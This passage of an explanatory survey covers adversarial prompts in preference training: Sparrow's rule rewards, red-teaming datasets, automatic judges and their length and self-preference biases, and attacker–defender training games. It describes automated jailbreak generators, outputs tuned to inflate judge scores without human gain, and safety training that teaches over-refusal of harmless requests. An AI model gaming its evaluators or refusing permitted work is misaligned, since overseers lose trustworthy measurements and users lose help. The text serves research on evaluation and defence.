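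DeepMind trained two kinds of reward model on these judgements. A preference reward model predicted which response people would choose. A rule reward model estimated how likely it was that the dialogue model had broken a given rule in a conversation. DeepMind used both scores in reinforcement learning.

Sparrow's rule judgements are absolute, so if an attack draws two threatening responses, its rule reward model can give both a low score. HH's relative comparisons still label one of them as better. Asking about one rule at a time also gives raters a narrower question than whether a response is "harmful", and shows developers which rule the model broke.

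DeepMind (2022) reports that after training, participants could still get Sparrow to break a rule 8% of the time, while the original dialogue model broke rules roughly three times as often. Raters also preferred Sparrow's responses to those of the baseline models more often than not. On factual questions, they judged that it gave a plausible answer and supported it with evidence 78% of the time. People therefore judged Sparrow better on both preference and rule-following, but DeepMind had changed several things at once, including the evidence, the preference data and the rules, so the overall comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adversarial conversations.

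The two kinds of judgement could also conflict. DeepMind's researchers noted that some people who rated preferences had never done the probing task, and may have chosen answers that broke the rules. Someone who has not seen a rule against giving medical advice, for instance, might well prefer a confident diagnosis to a suggestion to see a doctor. The preference reward model would then learn to reward an answer that the rule reward model penalises. Even with careful raters, a higher preference score would not show that the model was following the rules, because the raters would have been judging which answer they preferred rather than whether it broke a rule.

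Chehbouni and colleagues cite the Sparrow research as evidence that training that improves rule-following can also increase gender bias.

### Adversarial prompts in later datasets

Later public datasets vary widely in how many adversarial prompts they contain and who judges the responses. The table compares HH with three of them.

| Dataset | Adversarial prompts | Who wrote the prompts | Who judged the responses | Standard |
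|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | About 27% of comparisons | Crowdworkers | The same crowdworkers | More helpful and honest, or more harmful |
| BeaverTails | Essentially all | Mostly Anthropic's red-teamers | Crowdworkers | Helpfulness and harmlessness, separately |
| UltraFeedback | About 5%, built around falsehoods | Users, researchers and language models | GPT-4 | Instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness |
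| WildJailbreak | Most, including harmless ones in the form of attacks | Language models, using real users' tactics | No preference labels | Refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones |

*BeaverTails* (2023) introduced a dataset that reuses the opening questions from Anthropic's attacks, with new responses and labels. For each pair of responses, people chose the more helpful one and, separately, the more harmless one. A detailed answer to a dangerous question can therefore be rated more helpful but less harmless than the alternative, and developers can decide later how much weight to give each rating. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) uses 10,000 examples from the dataset to train models that balance helpfulness and harmlessness differently.

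*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) extends this work with a dataset that also records the type and severity of harm. It includes both separate labels and single overall preferences, so the researchers could compare them. With single preferences they used ordinary RLHF. With separate labels they trained a reward model $r$ for helpfulness and a cost model $c$ for harm, then looked for the answering model $\pi$ that solves

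$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le d,$$

where $d$ is the amount of expected harm they would tolerate. Once the model is within the limit, refusing more requests earns it nothing extra, which removes one incentive for needless refusals. The limit applies to an average, however, so a few very harmful responses can still get through if the rest are safe enough.

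Models trained with separate labels were significantly safer than models trained with single preferences, and they did better on helpfulness and harmlessness than models trained on BeaverTails. The labels and the training method changed together, so part of the advantage over single preferences may come from the constraint in the training method.

Unlike red-teaming datasets, UltraFeedback consists mostly of ordinary prompts. Its few adversarial ones, which include questions from TruthfulQA and others with false premises, test accuracy more than resistance to misuse. *UltraFeedback* (2023) reports that a reward model trained only on this data, with GPT-4's judgements as labels, matched human preferences 66.8% of the time on average across several benchmarks, more than six percentage points above the other open reward models. Ordinary prompts and automatic labels were therefore enough to predict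 many human preferences, but the benchmarks measured qualities such as helpfulness and summary quality and did not test responses to attacks.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) collected tactics that real users had tried on chatbots, then used language models to combine them with harmful requests. To reduce needless refusals, the resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, also includes generated harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones. Some are direct questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process, and others wrap an innocent request in the elaborate framing of an attack.

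Harmless prompts that look harmful make it harder for a model to rely on surface features. In HH, the helpfulness half is full of subjects like cooking and history, while the other half is full of slurs and crime, so a model can often guess from the topic alone whether to refuse. Anthropic saw some need for overlap, and at one point suggested that workers on the helpfulness task try requests that only seemed bad, such as making an angry, foul-mouthed email friendly. WildJailbreak includes such overlap on a large scale. It gives one target response to each prompt instead of a preference pair, so the model learns by imitation, and a prompt wrongly labelled as harmful or harmless directly teaches it the wrong behaviour.

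## Automatic judges as a substitute for human raters

When an experiment on generated prompts reports that training improved the answering model, a judge model usually made that assessment. Most of these assessments come from the benchmarks MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Their developers checked them against human votes, but the checks tested a judge's ability to rank very different models more than its ability to detect a small improvement in one model.

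### The three benchmarks

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, wrote 80 questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. Each question has a follow-up. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 can either compare two models' answers or grade each answer separately from 1 to 10, and training papers usually report the separate grades.

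The same paper introduced Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. Users ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The rankings from these votes became the usual measure of human preference for checking automatic benchmarks.

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions from five existing collections, including Anthropic's HH. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the reference responses and is also the judge. It compares each reference response with the tested model's, presented in random order, and outputs the probability that the tested model's is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

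Li, Chiang and colleagues built Arena-Hard from 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, 2024). GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for problem-solving. The researchers dropped prompts with fewer than six, then took two prompts from each of 250 topics. The judge model writes its own answer, then compares the tested model's response with one from an older GPT-4 on a five-point scale, once with each response shown first. According to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, version 2 has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges. Li and colleagues' published validation figures are for the first version.

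All three benchmarks mainly test helpfulness, so a good score is weak evidence of how a model handles attacks. AlpacaEval's documentation warns that the benchmark does not measure the harm a model could cause.

### How length control works

Judge models tend to favour long answers. The MT-Bench prompt, which Lambert reprints, instructs the judge to ignore length, but such instructions don't reliably remove the bias. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and padded each one with a reworded copy of its list. GPT-4 preferred the padded version 8.7% of the time, and two weaker judges each preferred it 91.3% of the time.

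*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how much response length could distort a win rate. GPT-4 Turbo's responses beat its ordinary ones 22.9% of the time when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% of the time when it was asked to give as much detail as possible.

Their solution is a regression that predicts the judge's choice from three things:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\!\big(\Delta\ell / s\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big).$$

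Here $m$ is the tested model, $b$ is the reference model, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length between their responses, and $s$ is the standard deviation of those differences. The tanh levels off, so each additional word counts for less. The term $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$ for the reference model. The length-controlled win rate is the fitted regression's average prediction over all the instructions with the length term set to zero.

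Suppose the model term is −0.4, the instruction term is zero, and $\phi$ is 0.8. If a response is one standard deviation longer than the reference, the length term is $0.8 \times \tanh(1) \approx 0.61$ and the predicted chance of winning is 55%. Without the length term, the predicted chance is 40%.

Length control narrowed the gap between the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 Turbo, which then scored 41.9% and 51.6%. The correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The largest falls in rank were among preference-trained open models, which is consistent with the idea that they had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

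*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression used for length control needs both long and short responses from each model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If training makes nearly every response longer than the reference, the regression has little data for estimating how the model would do at equal length.

Arena-Hard has an optional style control that adjusts for headings, bold text and lists as well as length. Asking Llama 3.1 70B for more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5 without this control, but lowered it from 41.7 to 39.8 with the control applied.

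### Single comparisons and rankings

Agreement is the share of individual comparisons in which the judge and a person choose the same response. Rank correlation measures how similarly the judge and people rank a set of models. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when the two rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. When both sides picked a winner, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81%. But agreement ranged from about 70% for closely matched models to close to 100% for models of very different quality.

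The first version of AlpacaEval compared each judge's choices with the majority view of several crowdworkers, and each judge's ranking of nine models with the human ranking.

| Judge | Agreement with the majority | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with AlpacaEval's prompt | 69.2% | 0.97 |
| One person | 65.7% | 1.00 (by definition) |
| Always choosing the longer response | 62.2% | 0.27 |
| ChatGPT | 57.3% | 0.72 |

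Always choosing the longer response agreed with human raters more often than ChatGPT did, but it ranked the models much less accurately. Random mistakes mostly cancel out over hundreds of comparisons, while a consistent preference for length keeps favoring models that write longer responses. The correlations are rough because they are based on only nine models.

A judge can make many mistakes and still rank models well. In a hypothetical example, five models each answer 100 prompts, and both people and a judge compare every response with a reference.

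| Model | Wins according to people | Wins the judge misses | Losses the judge counts as wins | Wins according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 24 | 6 | 62 |
| B | 65 | 20 | 10 | 55 |
| C | 50 | 17 | 13 | 46 |
| D | 46 | 13 | 17 | 50 |
| E | 20 | 6 | 24 | 38 |

The judge is wrong on 30 of every 100 comparisons, but the only change to the ranking is that C and D swap places. Each is one place out, so Spearman's correlation is

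$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times 24} = 0.9.$$

Now suppose that C and D are the same model before and after training on adversarial prompts. Training raised the win rate by four points when the judge rated the responses, but lowered it by four when people did. The correlation of 0.9 does not reveal this disagreement, and adding five more models that the judge ranks correctly would raise the correlation to 0.99.

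### Why a few points may not be a gain for people

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) likewise argues that, in automatic judging for search, including systems of very different quality can inflate the correlation even if the judge struggles to separate the best ones. The chat benchmarks show signs of this. Dubois and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between length-controlled AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena over 38 models. Li and colleagues found 0.92 for 20 leading models, though they also used a different version of the human ranking.

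A benchmark can also correlate highly with human rankings but fail to separate most pairs of models. In the same comparison, MT-Bench had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, but its confidence intervals separated only 22.6% of model pairs, compared with 87.4% for Arena-Hard.

Training experiments compare two versions of one model, which are usually close in quality, and GPT-4 agreed with people least on such close comparisons. The two versions may also differ in features that a judge overvalues, since training can make every response longer or add headings throughout. More test prompts would reduce the random error but not this bias.

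*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested five judges on stronger, more closely matched models. It used 4,000 comparisons between nine models from Chatbot Arena, each with a human vote. Median agreement with the human votes was only 0.22 on Cohen's kappa, where chance scores 0. Agreement was low partly because one user's vote is noisy and because a tie from the judge always counted as a disagreement.

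Rankings varied widely with the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite put 34 of the 36 pairs of models in the same order as the human votes. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 matched on 30, and GPT-6 Luna matched on 21. Guessing would match on about 18. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result. Larger models did not match the voters better, although their judgements could still have been more accurate.

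### Favouring related models

A judge model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so it helps to compare its choices with human votes on the same responses. Arena reported in September 2026 that judge models preferred their own responses 70% more often than people did.

Han and Kim looked for the same bias towards models from the judge's own company. Compared with human voters, Opus 5.5 favoured Anthropic's models over other companies' by 17 percentage points, and Flash-Lite favoured Google's by 19. But Haiku 4.5 was biased against Anthropic's models, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's models over OpenAI's. Choosing a judge from another company therefore doesn't guarantee neutrality.

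This matters for preference training because a strong model often supplies the training responses or labels. A model that has learned to write like GPT-4 may do well with a GPT-4 judge for that reason alone. AlpacaEval's documentation warns of this, though its developers found the effect smaller than the bias towards longer answers.

### Problems with the human votes

Chatbot Arena's votes are an imperfect standard too. When LMArena adjusted its human rankings for length and formatting in 2024, the order of the models changed. Voters may also miss factual errors. In July 2026, Arena added a leaderboard that considers both factual accuracy and preference.

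Developers can tune a model to appeal to LMArena's voters. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customised for human preference. LMArena said in a statement reprinted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer, and that LMArena would add the publicly released version to its site.

Another dispute shows how easily people confuse automatic judges' verdicts with human votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 critique of Arena, reported that training on the site's data could raise performance by as much as 112%. Arena replied that the experiment had used Arena-Hard, which is scored by a judge model, and so didn't show any gain in human votes. The two have since become harder to tell apart, because Arena now publishes automatic scores for new models while it waits for votes to accumulate.

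### Training a model to please the judge

In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a system to raise a judge's scores. They left the answering model unchanged and trained a second model, the generator, to write preambles, which are extra instructions placed before each question. The generator wrote two preambles for every training question, and the answering model responded once with each. The judge, Command R+, graded both responses from 1 to 10 without seeing the preambles. Training then made the generator more likely to write the preamble that led to the higher-scoring response.

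The preambles raised the MT-Bench score of Command R7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, from 7.29 to 7.93. In blind ratings, human experts gave the responses an average of 6.22 without the preambles and 6.24 with them. With 240 ratings for each setup, the human evaluation could have missed a small improvement, but there was no sign of one as large as the increase in the automatic judge's scores.

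The judge's scores rose especially sharply on maths and reasoning questions, but accuracy across the three models tested fell from 45.9% to 44.2%. Alazraki and colleagues suggest that the judge was rewarding layout, since the new responses set out their reasoning in separate paragraphs with clear headings.

Using a different judge did not expose the problem. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku were not used in training, yet all three gave higher scores to the responses written with preambles. On Arena-Hard, the score rose by 3.5 points with Command R+ as the judge and by 1.2 with GPT-4. Only part of what the generator had learned was therefore specific to Command R+, and the rest worked on judges in general.

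This was a direct attack on the judge, with only a weak penalty for drifting from the generator's starting behaviour. Ordinary preference training optimises for a reward model, which usually isn't the test judge but may score responses similarly.

### When the reward model and the judge share errors

The reward model and the automatic judge can share errors. A developer might train the reward model on GPT-4's preferences, as in UltraFeedback, and then test with GPT-4 Turbo. Even if the two models don't share an origin, both may have learned from people who preferred long, confident answers. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI, warn that reward models can pick up flattery and superficial preferences about style from their training data.

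Let the reward be $r = q + s + u$ and the judge's score be $j = q + s + v$, where $q$ is the quality people care about, $s$ is the error that the reward model and judge share, and $u$ and $v$ are their separate errors. Suppose training raises the reward by ten points: two from better content, five from headings that both models overscore, and three from a phrase that only the reward model overscores. The judge's score then rises by seven points, although people would see a gain of only two.

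Adversarial prompts may worsen the effect of a bias shared by the reward model and the judge, because a search for low rewards also finds good answers that the reward model scored too low. If it scored them low for being plain, training teaches the answering model to write more elaborate answers, and a judge with the same bias treats the change as a corrected weakness. Comparison with a control copy trained on ordinary prompts with the same reward model would not necessarily remove this error, because the control's prompts were not selected for low rewards and may trigger the bias less.

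Different judges tend to disagree with people on the same cases. Han and Kim looked at comparisons on which Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all picked a winner. All three disagreed with the human vote on 15.8% of them, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. Han and Kim also report that in Arena's study, when twelve judges all chose the same response, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

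Those figures don't prove that the judges were wrong, because if a user votes for a clearly worse answer, every competent judge will disagree with that vote. Averaging over many votes removes most of this noise. After doing so, Han and Kim found that the judges shared a wrong conclusion on only one of the 23 pairs of models with a clear human winner. This is reassuring for comparisons between separately built models, but none of those judges was closely related to a reward model used to train the models being compared.

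### Unrelated judges and human spot checks

Researchers can best address these worries by testing with judges unrelated to the reward model and having people check a sample. Some evidence supports using unrelated judges. Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large ranked five models in the same order, even though the win rates differed. The smaller Arena-Hard gain with GPT-4 as judge suggests that an unrelated judge can also remove errors specific to the first judge.

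A second judge is more useful for flagging doubtful conclusions than for confirming them. Luna found a clear winner between two models in 14 cases and was right in seven. Requiring Haiku to agree left eight conclusions, seven of them right, but 15 of the 23 pairs then had no conclusion. Combining Haiku with Flash-Lite gained nothing, because both were right on 22 pairs and wrong on the same one.

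Combining several judges has had mixed results. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed combining diverse models, and Li and colleagues found that averaging two judges slightly improved Arena-Hard's correlation with human rankings. In Han and Kim's study, however, a majority vote of all five judges did worse than the best single judge. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on models' use of software tools, found that a jury of six only matched the best single judge.

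Human checks address the problem more directly, because they can reveal an error that every judge shares. Han and Kim recommend using a small set of human labels to find out which judge suits the task. In a training experiment, blind human comparisons of the two trained copies would test the gain itself. With 100 comparisons, the 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points, and with 400 it is about five. A check of that size can reveal that a large gain appears only in the judge's evaluations, but it can't confirm a gain of two or three points.

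Crowdworker comparisons for AlpacaEval cost about $300 per 1,000, so 400 would cost roughly $120 at the same rate. Comparisons on difficult technical prompts would cost more, since they need raters who can tell whether a well-presented answer is correct.

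## A two-player game against a safety classifier

A generator that imitates human attackers cannot adjust to the model it attacks. Zheng and colleagues trained a generator by reinforcement learning to find prompts that the current answering model handled badly, then trained the answering model on those prompts, and alternated between the two. A safety classifier scored the responses throughout, so the experiment tests how much training on adaptive attacks can raise the classifier's scores for those responses, but offers little evidence about human preference.

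### How the game works

Both players are seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. The answering model $\pi$ tries to raise the quantity below, and the generator $\mu$ tries to lower it:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\mu}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\big[V_{\pi}(x)-\beta_{\text{div}}\,R_{\text{div}}(x)\big].$$

Here $V_{\pi}(x)$ is the answering model's average score on prompt $x$, where a response's score is the classifier's probability that the response is safe. $R_{\text{div}}(x)$ is higher when a prompt differs from those the generator wrote before, and $\beta_{\text{div}}$ sets the weight of this term. The diversity term depends only on the prompt, so it affects the answering model only by changing which prompts that model receives. The main change from ordinary preference training is that the generator's prompts replace the fixed prompt set $D$.

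Zheng and colleagues trained both models before the game began. They had Gemini 1.0 Pro reword attacks from Anthropic's red-teaming data, then used 20,000 of the rewordings to train the generator to turn one attack into another. They trained the answering model to imitate 53,000 conversations that users had shared online.

The answering model then trains for 200 steps on the generator's prompts, the generator trains for 400 steps against the updated answering model, and the cycle repeats. Both use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits the size of each update. The drift penalty compares each model with its version from the previous round, whereas standard preference training uses a frozen copy from the start of training. Small changes permitted in each round could therefore add up to a large one.

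Unanswerable prompts are less of a problem in safety, because a model can always refuse a harmful request and the classifier should accept the refusal. A generator rewarded for eliciting unhelpful answers, however, could succeed by writing prompts that no model can answer well. One alternative is to reward it for regret, which is roughly how much better the model could have done.

### Why the generator collapses onto one kind of prompt

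Suppose the generator can write three kinds of prompt, and the answering model's average safety scores on them are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. An even mixture gives an average of about 0.37, while writing only the first kind gives 0.2, so the generator does best by dropping the second kind even though the model handles it almost as badly. Zheng and colleagues argue formally that, without a diversity term, the generator's best strategy is to put all its probability on the single prompt that the model answers least safely.

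They also analyse a version of the game that rewards the generator for entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. If $\eta$ is the weight on entropy, the best strategy gives each prompt a probability proportional to $e^{-V_{\pi}(x)/\eta}$. In the example, a weight of 0.1 gives shares of 72%, 27% and 1%. A weight of 0.5 gives 44%, 36% and 20%, which spreads the prompts more evenly but uses a fifth of them on something the model already does fairly well. In the experiments, a moderate diversity weight worked best.

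The experiments used two other diversity rewards, averaged together. One penalizes repeated wording:

$$R_{\text{words}}(x) = -\frac{1}{5}\sum_{n=1}^{5}\text{SelfBLEU}_X(x,n),$$

where $X$ is the set of earlier prompts and SelfBLEU measures how many of the new prompt's sequences of $n$ words also appear in them. The other penalizes repeated meaning:

$$R_{\text{meaning}}(x) = -\sum_{x'\in X}\frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(x')\rVert}.$$

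Here $\phi$ is a sentence embedding, which represents a text as a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The fraction is the cosine similarity of two prompts' embeddings. A generator could avoid the first penalty by rewording the same request, but the second would still apply.

Without these rewards, the generator did collapse. It turned a prompt about a drug and another about explosives into nearly the same question about concealing a crime. With the rewards, its versions of those prompts stayed on their original subjects.

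### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Zheng and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the game approaches a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on by changing its own strategy alone. They measure the distance from equilibrium by

$$\text{NEGap}(\pi,\mu)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\mu)-\min_{\mu'}J(\pi,\mu'),$$

where $J$ is the quantity the players are fighting over. The gap is zero at equilibrium. After $T$ rounds, it is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{T}$, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

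This result applies to each player's average strategy over all rounds, but the experiments used the final models, which can behave differently from the average. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, players who keep countering each other's last move may cycle forever, even though their average play approaches an even split among the three moves. The proof also assumes that every update finds the exact optimum and that both players start by giving all possible texts equal probability. Neither assumption holds for a pretrained language model trained for a few hundred steps.

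The bound is also very loose at this scale. The answering model's part of it is $\sqrt{2\ln|\mathcal{Y}|/T}$ if rewards are at most 1, where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible responses. Llama 2 chooses from 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and could write up to 512 of them per response, so $\ln|\mathcal{Y}|$ is about 5,300. The bound therefore stays above 1, too high to rule anything out, for about the first 10,600 rounds. The published training curves cover 800 steps, enough for two turns by the answering model and one by the generator.

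Even a perfect equilibrium might not be desirable. If the classifier gives every refusal the top score, refusing all requests, including harmless ones, is an optimal strategy for the model. The theorem gives no reason to expect a better result. In practice, the drift penalty and the short training probably keep the model from refusing everything.

### Most of the gain came with diversity

The table shows attack success rates after each kind of training. The Anthropic test has 2,000 held-out prompts from the same collection as the training attacks. BeaverTails provides 700 prompts, and ToxicChat provides 360 that people identified as successful attacks on Vicuna, an open chat model.

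| Training | Anthropic red-teaming | BeaverTails | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30.18% | 34.22% | 37.50% |
| Standard preference training | 10.89% | 8.28% | 24.06% |
| Game | 9.27% | 7.81% | 21.88% |
| Game with diversity rewards | 4.54% | 3.44% | 14.37% |

Standard preference training used a fixed set of Anthropic's attacks and the same total number of training steps as the game. The comparison is fairly close, but because both methods trained on attacks, it tests only whether adaptive attacks work better than fixed ones, not whether either works better than ordinary requests.

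The game alone made little difference. It beat standard training by about three responses on BeaverTails and seven or eight on ToxicChat, and even the 1.6-point difference on Anthropic's prompts could be chance. Adding diversity rewards helped much more, accounting for 74% of the total gain over standard training on Anthropic's prompts, 90% on BeaverTails and 78% on ToxicChat. The same pattern appeared in a separate experiment on jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's training. Attacks succeeded 16.67% of the time after standard training, 15.36% after the game alone and 10.42% after the game with diversity rewards.

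However, diversity can't be the whole explanation, because the human attacks were already more varied than the generated ones. On the paper's diversity scale, Anthropic's original human-written prompts scored 0.91, while the game's generator scored 0.52 without diversity rewards and 0.70 with them. The human prompts were much weaker, succeeding 16% of the time against three other models, compared with 45% and 49% for the two generators. The diversity rewards seem to have helped by restoring some of the variety that the search for strong attacks had removed.

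Diversity rewards also worked better when the target kept improving. For a generator trained against a fixed model, these rewards reduced attack success on the other models from 38% to 34%. In the game, they raised it from 45% to 49%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the fixed target was so easy to attack that the generator didn't learn attacks that were both varied and strong.

Standard training on a fixed set of strong, varied attacks from the finished generator would have been a useful extra control. Without that control, it's unclear how much of the benefit comes from the prompts themselves and how much from updating them during training. The published version does compare the game with SafeDecoding, a method that makes safety disclaimers more likely as the model writes. SafeDecoding reduced attack success to 7.76% on Anthropic's prompts, which was better than the game without diversity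 but worse than the game with it.

### What the classifier measured

All these attack success rates come from Llama Guard, a seven-billion-parameter model that labels responses safe or unsafe. Zheng and colleagues also list Llama Guard as a common source of the training reward. If it provided the reward here, the reward and the test share the same errors.

A response can also be labeled safe without being good. In one published example, the model trained without diversity rewards replied to an attack by apologizing for not understanding the question, although the question was clear. That reply contains nothing unsafe for Llama Guard to flag. Many of the preferred responses in Anthropic's HH dataset were likewise harmless because they evaded the question. The model trained with diversity rewards instead explained why it would not help. People would probably prefer that reply, but nobody measured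 whether they did.

The 2024 preprint left helpfulness to future work. The version published at the EMNLP conference in 2025 added a test on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge. Average scores out of 10 were 5.82 after imitation, 6.11 after standard preference training, 6.02 after the game and 6.22 after the game with diversity. GPT-4 preferred the diversity-trained model's answers 35% of the time and the imitation-trained model's 16% of the time, and it rated the rest as ties.

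The MT-Bench result is some evidence that the safety training didn't make the model generally less helpful. The 0.11-point lead over standard preference training is too small to mean much on an 80-question benchmark. MT-Bench's ordinary questions could also miss a tendency to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. The published version still has no human evaluation and lists helpfulness as future work. Later work on reinforcement-learning games tracks helpfulness during development.

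*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on how well such classifiers match human judgments. On 100 prompt-response pairs, people agreed with one another about safety 83% of the time, with GPT-4 81% of the time, and with Llama Guard 78% of the time. On this small sample, the classifiers agreed with people nearly as often as people agreed with each other. Agreement could be lower on responses from a model trained to satisfy the classifier.

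The automatic evaluator and the human expert agreed less in cybersecurity. The evaluator marked every attack on four models as successful, while the expert put the success rates between 80% and 94%.

### Finding the attacks once

*Rainbow Teaming* finds varied attacks without training a generator. It fills a grid with prompts, arranged by ten categories of risk and ten styles of attack. At each step, a language model takes a prompt from the grid and rewrites it for a different square. The target model responds to the new prompt, and a judge model compares that response with the response to the prompt already in the square. The method keeps the prompt that drew the less safe response.

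The grid forces the search to cover all 100 combinations, so one very effective attack can't displace the rest. Prompts in different squares could still be nearly identical, so Samvelyan and colleagues discard rewrites that are too close to the original. Removing this filter raised attack success from 92% to 99%, but made the prompts overlap far more.

To test whether the attacks were useful for training, Samvelyan and colleagues filled 15 grids with a total of 1,500 prompts that attacked the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2-chat. They then trained the model to imitate refusals that a larger Llama model wrote for 1,200 of the prompts. On the other 300, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3% as judged by GPT-4, and from 95% to 0.7% as judged by Llama Guard.

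When they ran the whole search again on the fine-tuned model, 39% of the new attacks succeeded, which is far below the original 92% but far above the 0.3% on the 300 held-out prompts. The held-out prompts came from searches against the old model, so they tested whether fine-tuning had fixed the weaknesses those searches tended to find. The new search could look for any weaknesses that remained. Any attack success rate measured on a fixed set of prompts may be too low for the same reason, including those in the two-player experiment.

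Fine-tuning on refusals alone had little effect on the other measures. The average helpfulness score given by a reward model fell from 0.518 to 0.513, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 41.2% to 40.5%. Samvelyan and colleagues expect that mixing in ordinary helpfulness data would prevent this small loss, which fits the results from question answering. They also expect further rounds of search and fine-tuning to make the model more robust.

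### Adapting to the updated model

In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) tested repeated rounds of this kind. Their generator first attacks the original answering model. At intervals, they fine-tune the answering model to refuse the attacks found so far, which removes the reward for repeating them. They then reset the generator to its starting weights, so that it doesn't keep returning to its old methods, and search again. They pool the attacks from every round for the final fine-tuning.

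Yun and colleagues argue that a diversity reward is not enough if the target stays fixed, because the generator can produce many variations on an easy attack and never reach the harder ones. In their examples, a generator trained with PPO and an embedding-based novelty reward kept producing prompts about vulnerabilities in computer networks. The prompts were far apart by embedding distance, but all fell into a single one of Llama Guard's 11 hazard categories. The diversity scores in the two-player experiment relied partly on the same kind of distance, so they may overstate how many different weaknesses the generator found.

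For the main experiment, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned four small open models on refusals to 1,024 attacks from each method. They then tested each model against attacks from six methods, including Active Attacks itself. The table gives the average defence rate, which is the share of attacks that failed according to Llama Guard.

| Source of the training attacks | Average defence rate |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 39.59% |
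| PPO with a novelty reward, fixed target | 82.86% |
| GFlowNet, fixed target | 91.00% |
| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 99.71% |

A GFlowNet is trained to sample many kinds of high-reward prompt in proportion to their reward, instead of concentrating on the best. Updating the target as well increased training time by only about 6%. Active Attacks still has an average defence rate of 99.71% when its own prompts are excluded from the test, compared with 94.8% for the GFlowNet alone. But the test attacks came from generators trained before the final fine-tuning, so this result is more comparable to the 0.3% attack success rate in *Rainbow Teaming* than to the 39% from a new search.

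The comparison is more direct evidence for adapting to the updated model than the two-player experiment, because the GFlowNet could query the classifier the same number of times with and without the updates. However, all six sets of test attacks contain prompts meant to draw unsafe responses, and a model that refused everything would have a perfect defence rate. Yun and colleagues found little change on six benchmarks of general ability, but most of these use multiple-choice questions and none measures how often a model refuses harmless requests.

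Active Attacks lists some attacks that look harmless, such as questions about the standard treatment for tetanus and the laws against assault in Spain. Llama Guard put both under specialised advice, and the tetanus question is the only example given for one of the six hazard categories that the method is credited with finding in the answering model. Since the method pairs each collected attack with a refusal, training on a question like this would teach the model not to answer it. A generator that keeps searching for new kinds of attack will eventually find the classifier's mistakes as well as the answering model's, and fine-tuning will teach the model to refuse in both cases.

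## Attacker and defender trained together, and the effect on helpfulness

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 try to prevent over-refusal by training the generator and the answering model together, on harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Their answering models became much harder to attack, and some stayed about as helpful as before. Helpfulness depends heavily on what the training rewards besides refusal.

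### Why safety training leads to over-refusal

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe a system called Self-RedTeam whose rewards show how over-refusal arises. A classifier called WildGuard labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. The answering model gains reward if its response is harmless and loses reward if it is harmful. It also gains for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses for doing the opposite. If each part is worth one point, the totals are:

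| Response | To a harmful prompt | To a harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
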